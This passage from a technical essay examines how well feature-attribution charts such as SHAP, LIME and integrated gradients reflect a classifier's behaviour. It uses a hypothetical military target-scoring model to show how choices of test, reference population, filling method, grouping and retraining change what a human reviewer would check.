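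The most obvious objection is that relevance and contribution are different measures. SHAP shows how far each feature moved the output from its average, and nobody claimed that this would match a logical test of which features could be left out. A sequel, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), rejects this objection. It argues that a measure of importance is unacceptable if it gives zero to a feature of the greatest importance for a prediction, and its largest value to one that serves no purpose in any explanation and couldn't help anyone trick the classifier.

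The objection seems right about the mathematics, since neither side has made an error in it. But it is a weaker defence of showing the chart to a reviewer, who will probably check the longest bar first. With a classifier like the one above, the reviewer would spend time on the one report that couldn't change the decision.

The critics of Shapley values have since tried to repair them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) says people should give up the existing SHAP scores wherever rigour is paramount, but it keeps Shapley's formula and changes the quantity that the formula divides among the features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out conditions for a corrected score, mainly that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Other groups have also proposed replacements, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions one that uses measures of voting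 power from political science.

One definition that meets the main condition gives a group of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule then divides the 1 among the features. In the four-feature case, features 1 to 3 get a third each and feature 4 gets nothing. For the man in the worked example, contact and handsets get a half each.

Those halves are a better guide to what the reviewer should check, but with them alone he could no longer see how far above the threshold the man was, or that 60 of the 70 points came from the phone-data feed. To know that a group of features guarantees a decision, a program has to rule out every combination of values for the other features that would change it, and Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. An army that wanted to use both charts would have to train reviewers to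 tell them apart.

### How researchers test for a match

Theorems and counterexamples show what can go wrong. Researchers run tests to find out how well a method works on a particular classifier, and the common tests measure different things.

| Test | What researchers do | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Scramble the model and draw the chart again | Whether the chart depends on the model at all |
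| Deletion | Blank out the features with the longest bars and run the model again | Whether those features moved the scores more than others would have |
| Retraining | Take those features out of the training data and train a new model | Whether a classifier could do as well without those records |
| Known answer | Draw charts for a model, or a change to its input, whose effect they already know | Whether the method finds a cause when there is one to find |

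None of them predicts what will happen to one man's score when a reviewer corrects one report.

Randomisation is the easiest test to pass. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change drastically in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map for a scrambled network as for a working one. Those methods did little more than trace the edges of objects, which viewers had found convincing. The test can expose such methods, but passing it proves very little, because a chart with its bars in the wrong order would also change with the model.

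### Deleting the top features

Deletion is the most common test. Balfaqih and Arief ran a careful version of it on 5,964 shipment records with 47 features, including 38 yes-or-no columns for destination country and five for product type. For each of their six models, they replaced the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their average values in the training data and measured how far the predicted probability of air transport moved. They compared this with removing five features at random.

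| Features removed | Average change in probability | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Removing SHAP's top five features moved every model by at least 14.0 points, while removing features at random moved none by more than 7.2.

A well-known flaw of deletion is that it feeds the model impossible cases. The average of a yes-or-no column such as "bound for Zambia" might be 0.08, but a real shipment has either 0 or 1. The model's output for such a row may be a poor guide to how it scores real ones. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from each column, which kept the yes-or-no columns at 0 or 1. The results were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. This is reassuring, though they note that random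 values can still produce a shipment bound for two countries at once.

So SHAP and LIME do find features that these models use, which is solid evidence that the charts are more than decoration. But it is evidence about the order of the bars, not their length. In the worked example, removing the man's top feature, contact, lowers his score by 60 points, while removing one feature at random lowers it by 37 on average. SHAP therefore passes the same test, even though its handset bar is 20 points too short, an error the test cannot detect.

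When the deletion test removes two features, a correctly computed SHAP chart does no better than chance. Removing contact and handsets, the chart's top two, lowers the score by 60. Removing contact and site lowers it by 70, and removing handsets and site lowers it by 50, so the average for a random pair is also 60. Once contact is gone, removing handsets changes nothing, and a deletion test can't distinguish that kind of redundancy from a bad ranking.

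*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* used the same deletion score to compare several ways of explaining one classifier. It similarly cautions that such a score can rank explainers on the same model but doesn't show that any of them is faithful in absolute terms. SHAP and integrated gradients were about equal overall. The researchers also asked GPT, a large language model, to produce the contributions itself, and it did poorly, apparently giving negative values to words that raised the classifier's output.

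### An audit with a flat line

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, show what a deletion test looks like when it goes wrong. They used 253 records from Madagascar with 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production, and trained three kinds of model to sort regions into four levels of malnutrition. All three were almost perfect on held-back records. The researchers then replaced the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features with their averages and calculated

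fidelity = 1 − |change in prediction| / |original prediction|

For XGBoost, the tree model, fidelity with SHAP was 0.620 at every step. Blanking out three features changed its predictions by 38 percent on average, and blanking out 82 changed them by the same amount. The LIME figures were nearly the same.

The researchers blame the model's overconfidence. Its outputs were always close to 0 or 1, so in their account removing one set of features shifted a prediction by roughly the same amount as removing another. It is also possible that the top three features determined the predictions and the other 80 had no effect, in which case SHAP and LIME both found the right ones. A comparison with random removal, like the one in the freight study, could have distinguished between these explanations, but the audit did not include one.

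The paper's text also has the fidelity formula backwards. A value of 1 means that removing the top features did not move the prediction at all, so a good chart should produce a *low* value. Yet the paper calls LIME's top three features for the neural network "genuinely important", for instance, because fidelity was 0.984, which by the formula means that removing them moved the prediction by less than 2 percent. Removing SHAP's top three moved the same network's prediction by 16 percent. The researchers then average fidelity with a measure of the chart's stability to get a single Trust Score, and LIME scores 0.812 on that network while SHAP scores 0.729. A ministry that chose its charts by this score could end up with the method whose top features mattered less.

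The audit's more useful finding, which was incidental, is that SHAP's program for tree models returned zero for every feature in some cases where XGBoost's prediction was almost certain. If this happened with a target-score classifier, reviewers would see an empty chart for some of the people it had classified with the most certainty. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recommend first checking whether a model has overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its training data. That is sensible advice for any army that has few known fighters to train a model on and very many features.

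### Taking the features out and training again

Retraining avoids impossible cases. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from the training data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Sarpong and Commey call this family of tests ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Because the new model was trained without the removed features, inputs that lack them match its training data.

But the chart described the old model, and the retrained one may have learned something else. Take the classifier that adds 60 points if either an informant or a phone record links a man to a listed person. If the two sources nearly always agree, a model trained without the phone records will rely on the informants and lose almost no accuracy. The test would suggest that the phone records didn't matter, although the original classifier used them for everyone. Retraining is more useful for deciding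 which data to collect than for reviewing one man's score.

### Models and changes with known answers

The clearest way to check a chart is to compare it with a known answer. The simplest case is a plain weighted sum, for which exact SHAP values follow from a formula. Balfaqih and Arief used one to check their own SHAP program, and its values matched the formula's to within 0.000005. That verifies the program but doesn't test whether SHAP handles interactions, because a weighted sum has none. The classifier that detected snow instead of wolves is a more demanding test, since the researchers built the fault in, but only a very coarse method could have missed it.

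Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a second network to break the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, into 32,768 features. They trained simple classifiers on these features to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and calculated each feature's contribution with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they turned features up or switched them off one at a time inside the language model, and measured how much this changed its likelihood of choosing the word "wonderful" over "awful".

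For the more complex of the two classifiers, the attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP's correlation with the size of those effects was about 0.28, and the researchers found no reliable relation between SHAP and their direction, towards "wonderful" or towards "awful". Some of this gap may arise because the charts explained the added classifier, while the interventions acted on the language model underneath it.

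Their warning against treating agreement between methods as evidence still holds, as the worked example shows. SHAP and integrated gradients give the man identical bars, and both understate the handsets' contribution by 20 points.

In the part with known answers, Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. One edit added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and the other removed the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether the contributions picked out the features that the edit had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for the additions and 0.52 for the removals. The language model's own preference did shift in the right direction in 77 percent of the removals, so there was a change to detect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a removal spreads small changes over many features,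 none of them large enough to stand out. The experiment covered one small model and one task, and nobody has repeated it on tables of phone records.

If the weakness is general, it matters for people just below the threshold. A man with a listed contact and frequent presence near the flagged site, but only one handset, scores 40. He stays off the list because he hasn't changed handsets. When SHAP compares him with a reference person who has none of the features, it gives handsets a bar of zero, so a reviewer could not tell from his chart that a single mistaken handset report would double his score to 80.

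### Passing the tests for the wrong reason

A chart can also match the model perfectly and still mislead a reader, because models use some features only to correct others. Suppose some phone masts record more calls than others for purely technical reasons. People near those masts would seem to have more calls to listed numbers. A good classifier would learn to subtract points there to correct for this, and a contribution chart would show a negative bar for the mast.

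Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give contributions to suppressors, even when these have no statistical link to the outcome being predicted. Pixel flipping, the deletion test for images, also treats them as important. The paper counts this as a failing. But if the question is only whether the chart matches the model, the result is correct, because the classifier uses the mast and blanking it out would change the score. The reviewer is mistaken only if he takes the negative bar to mean that people who live near that mast are less likely to be fighters.

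## Who is the person being compared with?

Most charts of the man who scores 80 have compared him with an imagined person who has none of the three features and scores 10. The designers of a real system would have to choose whom to compare him with, and a different choice would change his bars but not his score.

### Four charts of one man

Suppose the reference person has contact with a listed person but neither of the other features, and scores 30. The man also has a listed contact, so contact explains none of the difference between their scores and gets a bar of 0. Frequent handset changes add all 40 joint points, because the reference person already has the contact, and the flagged site adds 10.

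If the reference person often changes handsets but has no listed contact, he scores 10. Handset changes then get 0 points, and the listed contact gets 60, made up of its own 20 points and all 40 joint points.

Programs usually compare a person with a whole population. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that this amounts to drawing one chart against each member of the population and averaging the bars. If half the population has none of the features, a quarter has only the contact and a quarter has only the handset changes, the bar for contact is 40 against the first group, 0 against the second and 60 against the third. The average across the population is 35.

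| Reference | Starting value | Contact | Handsets | Site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with none of the features | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Person with contact only | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Person with handset changes only | 10 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Mixed population | 15 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

All four charts are correct, but a reviewer who checks the longest bar first would start with the handsets in the second chart and with the contact in the others. He could also misread the handset bar of 0 in the third chart, which means only that the reference person changes handsets too. The man's score would still drop to 40, below the threshold, if his own handset record were wrong.

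Replacing the population with its average member is a shortcut that can compare the man with someone who could not exist. In the mixed population, the average member has a quarter of a listed contact and a quarter of a habit of changing handsets. The classifier gives this person 17.5, although the population's average score is 15, and the man's bars become 33.75, 18.75 and 10. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, avoided the same problem in census data by using 40 real people as the background, because averaging the numeric codes for occupations would have produced a code that matches no occupation.

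*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have an obvious neutral reference, and that the choice between zeros, averages and medians can fundamentally change the chart. The meaning of zeros depends on how a programmer coded the data. If he had recorded "keeps the same handset" instead of "often changes handset", a row of zeros would describe someone who changes handsets often, and the man's chart would switch from the first row of the table to the third. Averages avoid this problem, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows for the coding of gender in a simple model, but they again compare the man with a person who doesn't exist.

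### A reference for a besieged city

Analysts often use the classifier's training data as the reference population. This would be a strange choice for target scores, because engineers need many known fighters in the training data. If half the people in it were fighters with all three features and the other half had none, the man's bars would shrink to 20, 10 and 5, and the starting value would be 45. A reviewer might see short bars and conclude that there was little against him. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that the bars shrink almost to zero when the reference group clusters closely around the person, unless the model bends sharply nearby.

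Another option is to compare the person with the general population, but a siege changes that population. Suppose that before the siege 10 percent of residents often changed handsets and 10 percent were often near a flagged site. During the siege, 90 percent often change handsets, because phones break or families share them, and 60 percent are often near a flagged site, because displaced people shelter there. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody in either population has a listed contact.

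| Reference population | Starting value | Contact | Handsets | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents before the siege | 11 | 42 | 18 | 9 |
| Residents during the siege | 16 | 58 | 2 | 4 |

The man gets 27 points for things the siege has done to most of the city when he is compared with residents before the siege, but 6 when he is compared with his present neighbours.

The bars change because they depend on how unusual a feature is as well as on its weight in the classifier. If two features each add 10 points, and 90 percent of the population has the first while 10 percent has the second, a person with both gets bars of 1 and 9. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, count this as a fault, because the model treats the two features identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, answer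 that it makes sense for the more unusual value to get more of the credit, since the chart explains why a person's score differs from the average. Their answer seems right for the man's chart, but only if the reviewer knows which people were averaged.

The present neighbours seem the most defensible reference for a reviewer who wants to know what sets this man apart. This kind of explanation answers the question "why him and not them?", and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the background data should fit the question. In its example, a feature appears to protect a person from rejection when that person is compared with the whole training set. The paper recommends comparing the person with cases that received the opposite decision.

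Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar suggestion for loans. A rejected applicant can't become younger, so they would give the reference person the applicant's age, and the chart would credit only features he can change. The reference person for the besieged man could share whatever the siege has imposed on everyone. That reference person changes handsets, lives near a flagged site and scores 20, so the man's chart has a single bar of 60 points for contact. The reviewer would then know to check the evidence for that contact.

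The reference could also be the man himself with one report corrected. If he is compared with a copy of himself who has a stable handset, the chart has a single bar of 40 points, which is exactly how far his score would fall if the handset report were corrected. SHAP can therefore show the effect of an error in that report, but the ordinary chart doesn't, because it uses a different reference.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that a closer comparison group makes a better chart. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains a health model's predictions for men aged 62 to 75, first against the general population and then against other older men. When an older man is compared with the general population, much of his chart may simply reflect his age. Charts that used a comparison group chosen by a clustering program did substantially better than the general-population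 charts in both of the researchers' tests. The tests used health records, and nobody appears to have run them on displaced or besieged people.

A serious drawback of the local reference is that it can hide an out-of-date classifier. Whichever reference the chart uses, the classifier still adds 40 points when a person with a listed contact changes handsets. During the siege, changing handsets is almost useless for identifying fighters, yet it raises the man's score from 40 to 80. The reviewer would hardly notice the 2-point handset bar on the local chart, but could object to the 18-point bar on the pre-war chart. The local chart is therefore better for examining the man, and the pre-war chart is better for noticing that the classifier is out of date. A system could show both, but the reviewer would have more to read.

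The army would also need recent records of ordinary residents. Someone would have to decide who counts as ordinary, and that person could influence which bars in the chart are long.

### When the features go together

The population charts above use independent filling, which replaces the man's missing columns with values from other residents' records, regardless of his remaining features. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses conditional filling, which averages only over people who share the features already known. The two methods give different results when features are related, as they usually are in phone records, where someone who makes many calls has more chances to call a listed number.

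The objection to independent filling is that it creates impossible people. Suppose the classifier also uses the number of calls a person made. The program may keep the man's phone contact with a listed person but fill in another resident's count of zero calls. No such row appeared in the training data, so the classifier's score for it could be almost anything, yet that score is still used to calculate the man's bars.

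In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) measured the difference on simulated data whose conditional bars they could compute exactly. In their simplest test, with three features and a weighted sum, independent filling did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten features, the average error per bar was 1.18 with independent filling and 0.20 with their best method. TreeSHAP, which is supposed to take some account of dependence, did no better than independent filling.

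They then explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. They sorted the features into 12 related groups and added up the bars in each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most with their method and lowered it most with independent filling, so a loan officer would draw opposite conclusions from the two charts. If something similar happened with a target score, a man's phone records might appear as the main evidence against him in one chart and the main evidence in his favour in the other.

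However, their error figures assume the conditional bars are correct, so they measure only how far independent filling is from conditional filling and don't show which one a reader should want.

Janzing and colleagues favor the independent version and think that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake. In their simplest example, two features always agree and the model uses only one, but conditional filling splits the credit equally between them. For a targeting score, suppose half the residents live in a district where everyone is often near the flagged site, and nobody else is. The classifier adds 10 points for the site and doesn't use the district. The average resident gets 5 points from this, so a man who lives in the district is 5 above average. Independent filling gives all 5 to the site. Conditional filling gives 2.5 to each feature, because his district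 is enough to predict that he is near the site.

They reach this conclusion by treating the classifier as a machine with input slots. The chart shows what happens to the output when someone changes the value in one slot and the other slots don't change in response. It doesn't show whether living in a district causes a person to visit a site, which is a question about the world. On this view, an impossible person is just an unusual set of inputs. This explains well what the chart means, but it gives no assurance that the classifier behaves sensibly on such inputs.

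Conditional filling also breaks down when records are detailed. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of the man's exact values, learning any one of them identifies him. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets the whole difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same bar. A man with ten such features who scores 70 points above average would get ten bars of 7 points, however the classifier used them. Exact call counts and map coordinates are nearly unique to each person, so this could easily happen with target scores.

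Both problems appeared in a model of diabetes built from the records of 442 patients. The model was a weighted sum that used only three of its ten features, yet conditional filling gave bars to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data gave all ten features identical bars. An analyst can repair this by counting people with similar values as matches, but the bars then depend on how similar he requires the values to be.

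Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method suits a different purpose. Independent filling is true to the model because only features the model uses can get a bar, while conditional filling is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

Their example for the first purpose is a model that predicts whether borrowers on a peer-to-peer lending site will default. They let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order given by the applicant's chart. Applicants who followed the independent chart reduced their predicted risk far more than those who followed the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was a weighted sum in log-odds, and for such a model each bar in the independent chart is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces.

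Their example for the second purpose uses gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. Ranking genes by the conditional bars found more of the 40 than ranking them by the independent bars. A biologist cares about the disease, so would want to know about a gene that the model left out because a related gene supplied the same information.

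A reviewer of target scores is closer to the loan applicant. He wants to know which reports produced this score so that he can check them, and conditional filling could send him to a report that the classifier never read. Sarpong and Commey also recommend independent filling as the default for tree models on tabular data, with conditional filling alongside it where features are related for a structural reason. Neither solves the problem of the impossible people, so the designers would still need to test how the classifier scores them.

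An auditor may find the conditional chart useful. In a study of 25,535 Americans, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a bar under conditional filling because it is related to the inputs. They suggest using this to detect bias. If engineers removed religion or home district from a targeting classifier, a conditional bar for the removed feature could show that the scores still varied with it.

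### One report through two feeds

Intelligence services often receive the same fact more than once. Suppose the classifier has two feeds reporting that the man often changes handset, and either is enough to trigger the 40 joint points. His score is still 80, but with the original reference, his bar for contact rises from 40 to 46.7 and each feed gets 6.7. The two feeds total 13.3 points, down from 20 for the single handset feature.

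This happens because of the order in which features are added. Contact is credited with the 40 joint points whenever at least one handset feed is added before it, which is the case in half of the orders with one feed and two-thirds with two. Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, and contact's own 20 points bring its bar to 46.7. More copies of the report make the effect stronger.

| Feeds carrying the handset report | Contact | Handset feeds, bars added together |
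|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 |
| 9 | 56 | 4 |

With nine feeds, the reviewer would see nine bars of less than half a point each and probably ignore them all. But if the report the feeds share is false, the man's score is 40 and he should come off the list.

The designers can avoid this by treating the handset feeds as one player in Shapley's calculation. The program then adds or removes them all at once, and the bars go back to 40 for contact and 20 for handsets, however many copies there are. Adding up the copies' finished bars doesn't give the same result, because the program has already given each copy its own place in the order. More copies make it more likely that one comes before contact, where it adds nothing to the score.

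The error can also go the other way. If the classifier added the 40 points only when both feeds agreed, the three features would share them equally. Contact would get 33.3, and the feeds would get 26.7 between them. So adding bars within a source can understate its contribution when its features duplicate one another, and overstate it when they count only in combination.

*groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values directly for groups of features. This also reduces computation, since 30 features from six sources make only 64 combinations of sources. Aas and colleagues instead group correlated features and add their bars. They would use the same groups for everyone, since charts with different groups would be hard to compare.

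Grouping features by origin seems more useful to a reviewer than grouping them by correlation. He checks a phone record against something other than phones, so he needs to know how much of the score came from phones. However, a single bar for the whole phone-data feed hides which record mattered. A chart could let him open the bar and see the features inside, but the designers would have to warn him that the bars for those features may not add up to the bar for the source.

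Subtracting the grouped bar from the score doesn't reliably give the corrected score either. If only one of the two feeds is wrong, the score stays at 80, because the other still triggers the joint points. If both are wrong, the score falls by twice the length of the grouped bar, as it did with a single handset record.

The filling method also affects the bars. Suppose the classifier uses only the first feed, and the second always agrees with it. Independent filling gives the first feed 20 points and the second none. In a population where all three features are rare, conditional filling gives each feed about 6.7 points and lengthens the contact bar, so the chart looks as if the classifier used both feeds.

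An independent chart of this classifier is faithful, but the features it shows may be an accident of training. Some training methods pick one of several matching features and ignore the rest, while others spread the weight over all of them. Chen and colleagues make this point about genes. Two classifiers could give every resident the same score, with one relying on the first feed and the other on the second, and the man would get a different chart from each. A reviewer who saw no bar for the second feed could wrongly conclude that its reports had no value.

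### A reference for a picture

Integrated gradients also needs a reference, which for an image is another image. The method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the reference, so a pixel that matches the reference gets no credit, however much the classifier uses it.

Many programs use an all-black image as the default reference. Suppose a classifier's score falls by 100 points as a certain pixel goes from black to white. If that pixel is black in the image being explained, its attribution is 0 against a black reference, 50 against mid-grey and 100 against white. This could matter for the radar images of vehicles that the Sandia researchers studied, because a vehicle casts a dark radar shadow whose shape can help to identify it. A heat map drawn against black would leave out the shadow even if the network relied on it.

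Sarpong and Commey, summarising earlier work, say the black reference is almost always wrong for images and describe several replacements. One is the average training image, which for a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey. Another is a blurred copy of the image itself. A third is to draw many references from the training images and average the results, much as SHAP does with a population.

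The choice of reference also affects the images between it and the original. A straight line from a black image begins with very dim pictures unlike anything in the training data. The early steps from a blurred copy look more like real images, but blurring barely changes the middle of a large, even surface, so those pixels get almost no credit. Both references have drawbacks, so a reader needs to know which one the program used.

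### Telling the reader what the reference was

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity SHAP estimates. A chart that doesn't state its reference is therefore incomplete, like "ten degrees warmer" without "than what", and a more exact calculation would not fix that.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for researchers, and three of its items cover the choices in this section. Under these items, researchers should state what counts as a feature and how they grouped features, what reference they used, and how they filled in missing features. If the reference is a single case, they should say which one, such as an average or a blurred image. If it is a population, they should say where the cases came from and how many there were. No standards body backs the checklist. Google's 2020 guidance, which *Statistical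 Aspects of SHAP* cites, is more restrictive about single references and suggests using one only when there is an informative value to compare with.

These details take little space to report. Patel's study reports using 40 real training records as the background and the program's default method of filling in missing features. It also reports 12 features, with occupation counted as one feature instead of 15 separate yes-or-no columns.

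A reviewer needs the same facts that a paper should report, but in words he can use while assessing one man. For the chart that uses the besieged city as its comparison group, the line under the bars might read: "Compared with 1,000 adults living in the same district this month, who score 16 on average. Handset reports from both feeds count as one source." The designers could also print beside each bar how common the feature is, as in "Frequent change of handset: +2 (90 percent of the comparison group do this)". The reviewer could then see that the bar is short because the habit is common, and that the classifier may still depend on it.

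## Does the chart stay the same, and can it be manipulated?

Even a chart that states its reference may look different when the software draws it again. If a reviewer saw a long handset bar and a legal adviser who reopened the case a week later saw a short one, they would check different evidence about the same man with the same score. Random sampling, a retrained classifier, a regrouped feature or a different attribution method can change a chart by accident, and people can also change charts on purpose.

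### Drawing the same chart twice

LIME generates its altered copies of the case at random. KernelSHAP also randomly selects its background people and, when there are many features, the feature groups it tries.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much KernelSHAP charts change when the background records are redrawn. The researchers kept each trained classifier fixed and explained the same people five times, each time with 100 newly drawn background records, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. With one type of neural network and 988 German loan records, the same feature had the longest bar in all five charts for 92 percent of the applicants tested. With 45,000 borrowers and a classifier that predicted missed payments, this was true for only 32 percent. When the researchers compared each borrower's charts in pairs, the three longest bars belonged to different sets of features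 49 percent of the time.

Having many features seems to make this worse. In a medical dataset with 278 features, the top three differed in about 80 percent of comparisons, although the researchers had set the program to show only ten bars per chart.

Charts can also be unstable when the classifier is confident. One German applicant had a 94 percent predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, but no feature was among the top three in more than three of that applicant's five charts. The number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four charts.

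Patel also reran both methods, changing nothing between runs, on a forest of decision trees that predicts income from census data. Two KernelSHAP charts of the same person ranked the features almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.944 for LIME. KernelSHAP was probably much more consistent here than in the loan study because Patel apparently used the same 40 background people every time, and because charts of neural networks often vary more than charts of trees. If so, an army could remove much of the variation by fixing the background sample, but any chance quirks of that sample would then affect every chart.

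### Training the classifier again

An army would have to retrain its classifier as people's habits changed. Training also often involves random choices, so two equally accurate versions can rely on different features.

Balfaqih and Arief trained each of their six freight models 20 times and compared the five features that SHAP ranked highest each time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The gradient-boosted trees had an average overlap of 0.80, so two versions usually shared four or five of their top five features. A very small neural network averaged 0.38, or fewer than three shared features. They also trained each version on a different random 80 percent of the records, so the study does not isolate the effect of the seed, the number that sets the random choices. The rankings use each feature's average importance over 100 shipments,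 so the chart for a single shipment could vary more.

Top features overlapped less between different kinds of model. The six freight models had an average overlap of 0.44, about three features in five, though their average accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. One pair shared only one top feature.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP rankings from four tree models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model. For some defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the tree model's chart put earlier convictions first and the linear model's chart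 put age first.

The same can happen with target scores. Suppose a second classifier computes 25C + 35H and has the same threshold of 50. It puts forward the same people as the original, everyone who has contact with a listed person and often changes handsets. For the man with all three features, its chart gives 35 points to handsets, 25 to contact and none to the flagged site, instead of 20, 40 and 10. Each chart is correct for its own classifier, but a reviewer who starts with the longest bar would check the handsets first with the second classifier and the contact first with the original.

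Thackshanaramana goes further and attributes the whole difference to the kind of model, because two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had identical rankings. But those two models were probably identical themselves. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that boosted trees come out the same whatever the seed, unless the training uses random subsets of the rows or columns, and Thackshanaramana used default settings, which don't. Among neural networks of the same kind, where the seed does matter, 34.4 percent of the comparisons fell below 0.5. The linear model was also less accurate than the trees, at 79.2 percent against about 82 percent.

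### Regrouping a feature

Engineers often group numbers into bands, such as ages 20 to 29, for reasons unrelated to explanation. Patel tested how this affects a chart. Patel trained the income classifier on data from 32,561 people and then kept it fixed. A program replaced the age in each new record with the midpoint of a band before the record reached the classifier. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people in each, and explained the scores of the same 120 people each time.

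The age bar in the SHAP charts moved 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when Patel reran the method. The classifier itself hardly changed: at most 5.8 percent of the 120 predictions flipped, and its ability to rank people by income fell only from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, where 1 is perfect. LIME's age bar moved by more than its own rerun noise in only two of the six tests, partly because that noise is so large.

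The bars can change even when the person's own score does not. The classifier in the earlier example gives 0, 20, 60, 60 and 60 points for one to five handsets, with an average of 40. A man with three handsets scores 60, so his bar is 20 points. If a programmer groups two, three and four handsets into one band and treats everyone in it as having three, the man still scores 60. But people with two handsets now score 60 instead of 20, so the average rises to 48 and his bar shrinks to 12.

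Patel found that the order of the bars barely changed and that the top three features typically stayed the same. A reviewer who uses the chart as a list of things to check would therefore lose little. But a reviewer who adds or subtracts bars would be working with different numbers because of a choice that perhaps nobody recorded.

The opposite happened when the loan researchers redrew the background sample. The bar lengths changed very little by the researchers' measure, but many bars were so close in length that small changes reordered them. An army that tested only the order or only the lengths of its bars could miss a problem that the other test would have found.

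### Choosing another method

Krishna and colleagues (2022) made this problem widely known and called it the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the study compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Practitioners had no reliable way to settle such conflicts and relied on rules of thumb.

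*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and how they count interactions. Two methods can therefore disagree without either containing a mistake, as SHAP and the plain gradient do about the man's handset changes.

*GRANITE* looks for groups of people within which the methods agree. The worked example has two such groups. Among people with a listed contact, the score is 30 + 10L + 40H, which has no interaction, so SHAP, a narrow LIME and the gradients all give handsets 40 points and the site 10. Among people without a listed contact, all three give handsets zero points. A system could sort people into these groups before drawing the charts, which would make the choice of method matter much less. With hundreds of features, though, a program might need a great many small groups to remove every interaction.

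### When the slope changes and the score does not

Gradient-based heat maps can also change a great deal when an image is altered so slightly that a person would hardly see the difference, even though the classifier's answer stays the same. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies that found this, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2018) and by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019). Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to the shape of the function that the network computes.

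A gradient measures only the slope at one point. Suppose a score depends on one brightness value x between 0 and 1, and equals 60 + 0.2 × sin(100x). The score always stays between 59.8 and 60.2. At x = 0 the score is 60 and the slope is +20. At x = 0.031 the score is still about 60, but the slope is about −20. A gradient chart would therefore show brightness raising the score in one picture and lowering it in an almost identical one.

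An image has thousands of such values, which makes the effect easier to produce. For a small change δ to the image x,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · δ

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where ∇f is the gradient and H is the table of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function bends. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the score barely moves. The heat map changes by Hδ, which can be large if the function bends sharply. Neural networks often do bend sharply, and with thousands of pixels there are thousands of directions at right angles to the gradient.

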